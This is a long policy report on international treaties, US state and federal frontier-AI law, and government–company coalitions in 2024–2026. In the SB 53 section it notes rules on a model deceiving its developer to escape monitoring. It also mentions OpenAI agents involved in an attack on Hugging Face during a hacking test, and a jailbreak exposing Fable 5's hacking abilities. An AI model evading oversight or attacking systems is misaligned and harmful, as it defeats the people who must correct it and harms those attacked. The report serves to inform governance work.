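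Some websites wrongly report that the convention took effect in 2025. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), for example, includes an August 2025 update that says Britain, France, Norway and others have ratified the convention and gives 1 November 2025 as the date it takes effect. In the Dutch record, Britain and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed in its own name.

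The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. If Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay also ratified, the convention would become binding international law, but it would have no noticeable effect on frontier developers.

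#### What a signature is worth

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", a term that the Hungarian business site Portfolio explained in a September 2026 article based on an essay he wrote. The convention is hard law in form because it is a treaty, not a recommendation or code of ethics. In practice it has so far worked as a signal, because its institutions have not started work. A government that signs can immediately say it supports the world's first binding AI treaty, and the text is loose enough that signatories need not change much at home.

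Signing a treaty creates one legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory that built an AI system to rig its own elections would arguably break this rule, but the rule does not require signatories to pass laws, set up regulators or inspect companies. A state can end the duty by making clear that it no longer intends to join, as the United States did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

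Portfolio attributes the delay partly to procedure, since ratification often takes a vote in parliament and months of legal checks. It also gives a political reason. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties will begin to interpret it, and governments may not want shared expectations to build up while their competitors are not bound by the convention. The EU could go first because it already had the AI Act. This suggests that the convention will spread mostly among countries that have, or want, similar laws of their own.

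### Four stronger designs

Four proposals try to do what the convention doesn't.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international body that certifies countries. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) have the same aim in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, but designed their agreement for countries acting without the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include Yoshua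 Bengio, suggests that technically strong middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", should build advanced AI together.

| | Who has to join first | What it bans or licenses | How members check | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Enough large markets to make a certificate valuable | National regulators license civilian AI to common standards | An international body audits each country's regulation | Limits on products that embody their AI, and on chips sold to them |
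| MIRI's draft | The United States and China | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Registers of chips, inspections and intelligence | Chip controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Middle-power agreement | A group of middle powers | Work towards superintelligence | Members monitor each other and outsiders | Trade restrictions, which become more costly as the group grows |
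| Bridge-power project | A few countries with money, chips and researchers | Nothing outside the project | Members supervise their own laboratory | Possibly less access to the project's models |

#### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues model their proposed International AI Organization partly on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, and partly on the Financial Action Task Force.

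1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, such as tests that a developer must pass before release.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with its companies.
3. The organization checks whether the country's laws and enforcement are good enough, and certifies the country if they are.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting specialized chips to them.

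If the United States stayed out, a German carmaker that used Corvid's model to write its brake software could no longer sell that car in a certified country. The carmaker would have to find another developer, or Corvid would have to persuade the US government to seek certification.

Under the proposal, a country might have to impose the trade limits to keep its own certificate. This sensibly addresses a weakness in Barrett's example, where members lose money by restricting trade and may quietly stop. A country that kept buying from outsiders would risk losing its certificate and facing the trade limits itself. Certifying countries also means that companies need to show their secrets only to their national regulator, not to foreign inspectors.

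The import rule would be hard to apply. A laboratory can detect CFCs in a refrigerator, but it can't reliably tell from a car's finished software which model helped to write it, so customs officers would depend on paperwork from suppliers. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could try to protect a favoured developer by calling its work military.

#### A limit on computing

MIRI's draft is much stricter. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 so that inspectors can monitor them. Corvid's model, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would be twelve times the limit, so nobody could train it under the draft. The AI Act only requires extra safeguards for a model of that size.

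The draft also covers the hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, would have to register it and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen of them would then perform

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15

operations a second. They would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, and nearly five years to reach 10^24. So a laboratory small enough to escape registration could train small models freely but could not easily train a prohibited one.

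A developer could cheat by linking many small clusters. A hundred of them could perform 10^24 operations in 18 days if the connections caused no delay. The draft therefore restricts research into training across scattered sites. It also restricts research into more efficient training, because a fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve. If reaching the same capability took only a third as much computing each year as the year before, a run of 10^24 operations in three years' time could match one of 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is well above Corvid's run.

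The restrictions on research are the most troubling part of the draft. A better algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, which are easier to hide than a data centre, so looking for it means watching researchers. MIRI relies on legal prohibitions and several overlapping kinds of verification. It concedes that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

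#### Going ahead without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition for countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. Members would renounce work on superintelligence at home, jointly monitor for it elsewhere, and restrict trade in AI-related goods and services with countries that did not join. Each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying out, much as in Barrett's tipping-point example. If the coalition became powerful enough, it could treat a continuing attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' security.

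Members of the bridge-power project would pool chips, money and researchers to depend less on American and Chinese companies. They could write safety rules into the project's founding agreement, which would bind its laboratory more tightly than any treaty binds OpenAI today. The project is not meant to restrict other developers, so OpenAI would have no new duties, though it might face another competitor. The effect on OpenAI would be indirect. Governments with a good model of their own could more convincingly threaten to shut out a foreign developer, because their hospitals and banks would have an alternative.

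### Objections and replies

Critics of the stricter designs doubt that anyone could verify compliance. A government might hide a data centre, or secretly train a model on machines that it had registered for something else. MIRI replies that the scale of training depends on chips, which inspectors can count, and that a handful of companies control the supply of the most advanced ones. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, ranging from satellite images and whistleblowers, which need no permission, to inspections and chips that report their own location. MIRI's reply is fairly convincing for new data centres that use as much electricity as a city, but weaker for chips that companies have already sold without a register and for existing models, which fit on a few hard drives.

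Stopping AI development would also mean giving up medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. MIRI answers that people could keep using today's AI, and that the halt would last only until development could continue safely. Nobody knows how long that would be, and a twenty-year pause would sacrifice far more than a two-year one. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept almost any delay, while those who put the risk at one in a thousand may consider the halt a terrible trade. They disagree mostly about the size of the danger, which writing a treaty can't settle. The certification plan gives up much less, because its regulators license new models instead of forbidding them.

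Poorer countries would make a similar complaint, as they did over CFCs. An AI treaty might need an equivalent of the ozone fund, such as guaranteed access to useful models for countries that agree not to build larger ones.

Retaliation is the hardest problem for the middle powers. Amadori and colleagues argue that a large enough group could absorb the costs of a trade fight and impose serious ones in return. The minimum tax dispute casts doubt on this, because Japan, Germany and Britain faced American retaliation together in 2025 and still accepted an exemption. They would have more at stake if they believed superintelligence threatened their survival, and some of them control machines and materials that chipmakers cannot easily replace. But several also depend on the United States for defence, so Washington could threaten more than tariffs. The group would be most exposed at the beginning,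 when it had few members and its trade measures did little harm.

Another worry is that a treaty strong enough to work would put too much power in too few hands. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that knew where the world's large computers were and could shut many of them down. The draft's defenders can answer that the leading states would have to stop too, so neither could use the treaty to build a superintelligence of its own. Trager and colleagues reduce the danger by leaving licences to national regulators, while Bengio's group of contributors would spread the technology among more countries. Power over AI is not widely shared now either. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines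 on AI*). Still, giving two governments a list of everyone else's data centres, with no outside check on how they used it, would be an odd way to fix this.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to start with a short list of prohibitions and to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 that was already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign was run by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

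More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organization. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals.

The campaign endorses no particular red line but gives examples of two kinds. Some prohibit uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. Others prohibit systems with certain abilities, such as copying or greatly improving themselves without human authorization. Leaving the list open made it easier for people to sign, but governments would have to settle the details. For instance, one example would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down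 after losing control of them. A developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, so a strict version might prevent companies from releasing the weights of advanced models, as Z.ai does.

The organizers suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators that license developers and punish violations, and an international body that checks compliance. They had hoped that the New Delhi summit in February 2026 would endorse some initial red lines, but it did not. The campaign's website also describes a more modest goal for the end of the year, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them.

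Governments did not reach an agreement in time. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) was still urging them to open negotiations. The statement focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and asks for a limit that an independent authority can verify. It also welcomes a non-binding call for human control of frontier AI. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed that call, none of them from the United States or China, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Two months later, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

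The original deadline was probably never realistic, because it gave governments about fifteen months to agree on prohibitions and have them working. Even the unusually fast landmine treaty took almost two and a half years from Canada's invitation to entry into force, and it dealt with a weapon that everyone could already define. A tight deadline can still attract attention. The organizers report that they talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and that participants in all six of their workshops independently raised the same six kinds of risk. But the organizers chose whom to invite, so this is weak evidence that governments would agree.

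In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' own warnings require urgent international efforts to regulate AI.

The talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's example red lines, show how slowly governments can move even after more than a decade of discussion. Guterres wanted a binding agreement in 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva instead gave diplomats two more years to "elaborate" on a possible accord, without committing them to binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language and said that most countries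 supported work towards a treaty.

These talks take place in the same UN forum that Canada bypassed to ban landmines. The seven countries could likewise finish a treaty outside that forum and forbid their own companies to make such weapons, but the countries with the largest arms programmes would probably not join.

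## 2024–2026: state laws and federal power in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so its legislature has direct legal power over them that the European Commission lacks. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the first binding safety rules for these companies in their home country came from states. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws.

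### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote a bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or similarly severe harm. If a model did cause such harm, the state's attorney general could have sued.

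OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. They argued that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, that companies would stop releasing model weights, and that the federal government should regulate the subject instead. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic obtained several amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

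Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so this objection was probably not decisive. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the lawsuits over harm.

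Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that their report, which emphasized transparency, encouraged Wiener to try again. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025).

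### Three laws with one template

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
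| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with a new state office | Publish and follow a safety framework; give employees confidential ways to report concerns |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Required for serious safety incidents |
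| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and protects its model weights. Companies still choose their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but the attorney general can sue a company that ignores its framework or makes a misleading statement about following it.

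California's law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a company to weaken its commitments, for example by dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did.

California's SB 53 is stronger than the EU's AI Act in one important respect, because it clearly covers models still in testing, which the AI Act may not. It applies to a company that has started training a frontier model, even if nobody outside the company can use it yet. The framework the law requires must deal with risks from internal use, including a model getting around human oversight. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of these risks, normally every three months.

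The definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. It mostly requires death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently involved none of these. One category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a test of their hacking ability, so it is debatable whether the company had to report the attack.

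California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, while Corvid's maximum fine in Europe would be several hundred times that. A large developer might care more about bad publicity and the documents a lawsuit would expose. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to be based in California, but a Chinese developer with revenue under $500 million would escape the main duties.

#### Who audits the auditors?

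Illinois added an annual audit, the one duty that developers' voluntary frameworks had not already made familiar. Latham & Watkins (2026) call it a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. From 2028, an independent firm will check whether a large developer has complied with the law. This partly makes up for the state's lack of inspectors, but the developer has to find the auditor itself. An auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient, as accountants who audit companies do. Also, few people outside the laboratories know how to assess a frontier model.

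A state can reduce these problems by deciding who counts as a qualified auditor. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage, which would have given them a real incentive to seek a certificate. But if several bodies could certify the same model, developers might choose the least demanding one, just as shipowners looked for countries with lax rules to register their ships. Victims could also lose a claim because a certifier had missed something.

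### How the laws came to match

New York's law originally differed more from California's. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the March amendments brought the law closer to California's, narrowed it to fewer developers and reduced the penalties. They also added reporting and registration duties, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), so New York did not simply copy California's weaker law.

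Illinois then modeled its law, SB 315, on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows their definitions, thresholds and structure. This let legislators answer the complaint that each state was inventing its own rules, and it let developers reuse most of their paperwork in all three states. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Two days after the signing, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "what is essentially a national framework".

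On 3 September 2026, the laws' main sponsors called on developers to negotiate a shared plan for slowing down that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The five legislators, who included Wiener, thought that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act. Although they had just passed three binding laws, they turned to a voluntary agreement for the most urgent problem. A request from state legislators does not protect companies from the antitrust claims that such an agreement could attract.

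#### Does obeying someone else's rule count?

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to align the rules further by treating developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company would then have been able to meet California's requirements by signing a document that the state had not written and could not change.

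SB 53 accepts much less, giving no credit for following foreign rules and crediting federal ones only for incident reporting. The emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and it breaks California's law if it doesn't. Since the office can designate guidance, California could end up enforcing a federal document that isn't federally enforceable.

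In practice, a developer can still write one framework for both California and the EU, but it has to show each regulator separately that the framework is good enough.

### The federal campaign against state laws

Under federal preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Technology companies and their allies in Congress first sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

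The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

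An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to keep. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law on discrimination and other harms from automated decisions. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but legislators had already postponed the original law, so they clearly had doubts of their own.

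In Utah, the administration intervened before a bill had passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill with requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and whistleblower rights, much like California's. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

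The Federal Trade Commission took a third approach in July, when it asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

#### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could settle the matter with any certainty. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it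 to get state laws struck down in court.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. These areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases.

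On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company had already told California in 2024 that AI safety was a federal matter, but in 2026 there was a federal bill that might replace the state laws. A mandatory national rule can still be undemanding, so how OpenAI's position would affect safety depends on which rule Congress adopts and whether states may set stricter rules.

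### Company money in the 2026 elections

Much of the campaign money on both sides came from rival AI companies or their executives. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national regulation. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Public First, which has money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

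| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's better success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. The two groups clashed most directly over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law, both won their House races in November.

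Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI committees were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Two industry-allied committees still spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost, as did most of the Republicans AI committees had backed, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

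Democrats won almost everywhere, and Public First's own Republican candidates lost too, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes. Public First's co-founder therefore overstated the case in calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But AI did matter to voters. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice.

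### One national rule or many state laws

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. At a debate in December 2026, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify ages but restrict the data they can use to do it. He also warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

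This argument is good for AI laws in general, since the trade body counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It is weak against the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The trade body also estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the trade body's assumptions.

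A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims could live anywhere, and federal agencies have classified knowledge that the Illinois attorney general lacks. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks.

Fiefia replies that states acted because Congress had not. States can try different approaches, and Congress can later copy what works, as it might with Illinois's audits. He also said in the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI," so a federal rule that blocks new state laws could go out of date while Congress argues about amending it.

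A strict federal law would satisfy many defenders of state laws, so the two sides are closer than they sound. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. The two sides mainly disagree over whether federal law should set a ceiling on state rules or a floor that states may exceed.

A federal floor would raise the question of how to compare state and federal laws. If a federal law required incident reports within three days and said nothing about internal use, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker, but its regular summaries of internal risks would be stronger. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they would have to decide which protected people more. A clause-by-clause comparison would require companies to follow a mixture of both, which would protect the public better than a ceiling but would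 not give companies the single rulebook they want.

#### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states exceed its standards, which the earlier version would have prevented. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

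The Democrats' majorities are too small to pass such a law alone. They need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. Since Trump wants to limit state laws and most Democrats would presumably refuse a weak federal standard that states could not exceed, deadlock seems at least as likely as a national rule.

State laws remain in force until Congress or a court removes them, so federal deadlock helps the states. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments, any of which could adopt the shared template.

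### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The federal government can stop a developer under existing law. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

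US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This is how a rule about foreign trade came to apply inside Anthropic's own offices. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

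In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, and said the technique found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the researchers who found the jailbreak were reportedly at Amazon, and it gave access to the model's powerful hacking abilities.

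In late June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved organizations. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. These promises may be hard to enforce in court, but the Commerce Department could presumably reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them.

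Most AI agreements fail to secure compliance, but the company obeyed this directive within hours. The directive is still a bad model for a safety rule because it applied to one company, set no standard that others could follow, and ended in a private bargain. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI that summer to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request would have been harder to refuse after June, since other developers will have noticed how quickly the government could act.

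#### What foreign customers can do

A hospital in Lisbon that used Fable 5 lost access overnight because of an order that neither the hospital nor the Portuguese government had any say in. American customers lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not quickly tell which customers were foreign. If developers build systems to verify nationality, the next order could cut off only foreigners. Fewer American businesses would then complain, and the administration would have less reason to back down.

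A company may also depend on a restricted model without knowing it, because its software can send requests to the model automatically. National Law Review advises businesses to find these connections and be ready to reroute or disable them.

Brookings recommends that middle powers make their systems easy to move between suppliers and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A hospital with such a model on its own computers could keep using it whatever the US government ordered, though the model might be less capable or come from China. Building a national alternative gives only partial independence. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export controls.

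## June–December 2026: new coalitions of governments and companies

Between June and December 2026, governments and AI companies produced proposals, organizations and joint statements on frontier AI. The July attack on Hugging Face made many of them urgent. Most called for outside testing of models and faster warnings about accidents, but none gave anyone the power to fine or stop a developer. Only one of the new arrangements included both the United States and China. Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord in Washington but were not among the first signers of a similar text in Paris.

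### One group without China, another led by it

Political leaders met the heads of AI companies on 17 June at the G7 summit in Évian, France. ABC Color describes the meeting as the start of the contacts that led to Paris. The company heads called for a US-led group of countries without China.

Such a group would include the country where most leading developers are based and many of their best customers. Its members could discuss weaknesses in American models without a rival government present. The bank-capital rules of the 1980s started with an even smaller group, but Japan followed because its banks needed access to New York and London. Chinese AI developers earn little abroad, so they would feel less pressure to follow.

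China was building its own group. Ahead of that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China had proposed the organization a year earlier but had not won formal approval at the time.

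President Xi Jinping told the conference that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. He promised that over five years China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, as well as training programmes and cooperation centres, for developing countries. This offer is more practical than what most AI declarations contain, and it helps explain why countries with no frontier developer would join. But it places no duty on DeepSeek or Alibaba, and a country that depends on Chinese funding may be reluctant to ask for one.

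### Calls from inside the companies

Some of the pressure for rules came from employees of AI companies, who published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

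Four days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down together. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

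Inviting in outside evaluators was the easiest step to promise immediately, because a company can do it without its rivals' agreement and can also ask the evaluators to leave. The proposal for a shared pace prompted the antitrust lawsuit within days.

After a White House meeting at the end of the month, however, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", Duball reports. Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train their models, so slower AI development would probably reduce its sales.

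### Twenty-two leaders ask for testing

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement at the UN in New York. The text in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names under it: the president of the European Commission and representatives of 20 countries, with two from Finland. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch.

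The leaders made three requests.

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

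The first request asks companies to write "mandatory pre-deployment testing" into their own protocols. This would not make the testing a legal requirement, and a company's board could later remove it. The third request is more ambitious but more tentative, since it only asks governments to explore the idea. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors can visit nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in. The 22 leaders left open whether an AI body would have inspectors, and Hindustan Times points out that they did not say which thresholds would trigger a meeting.

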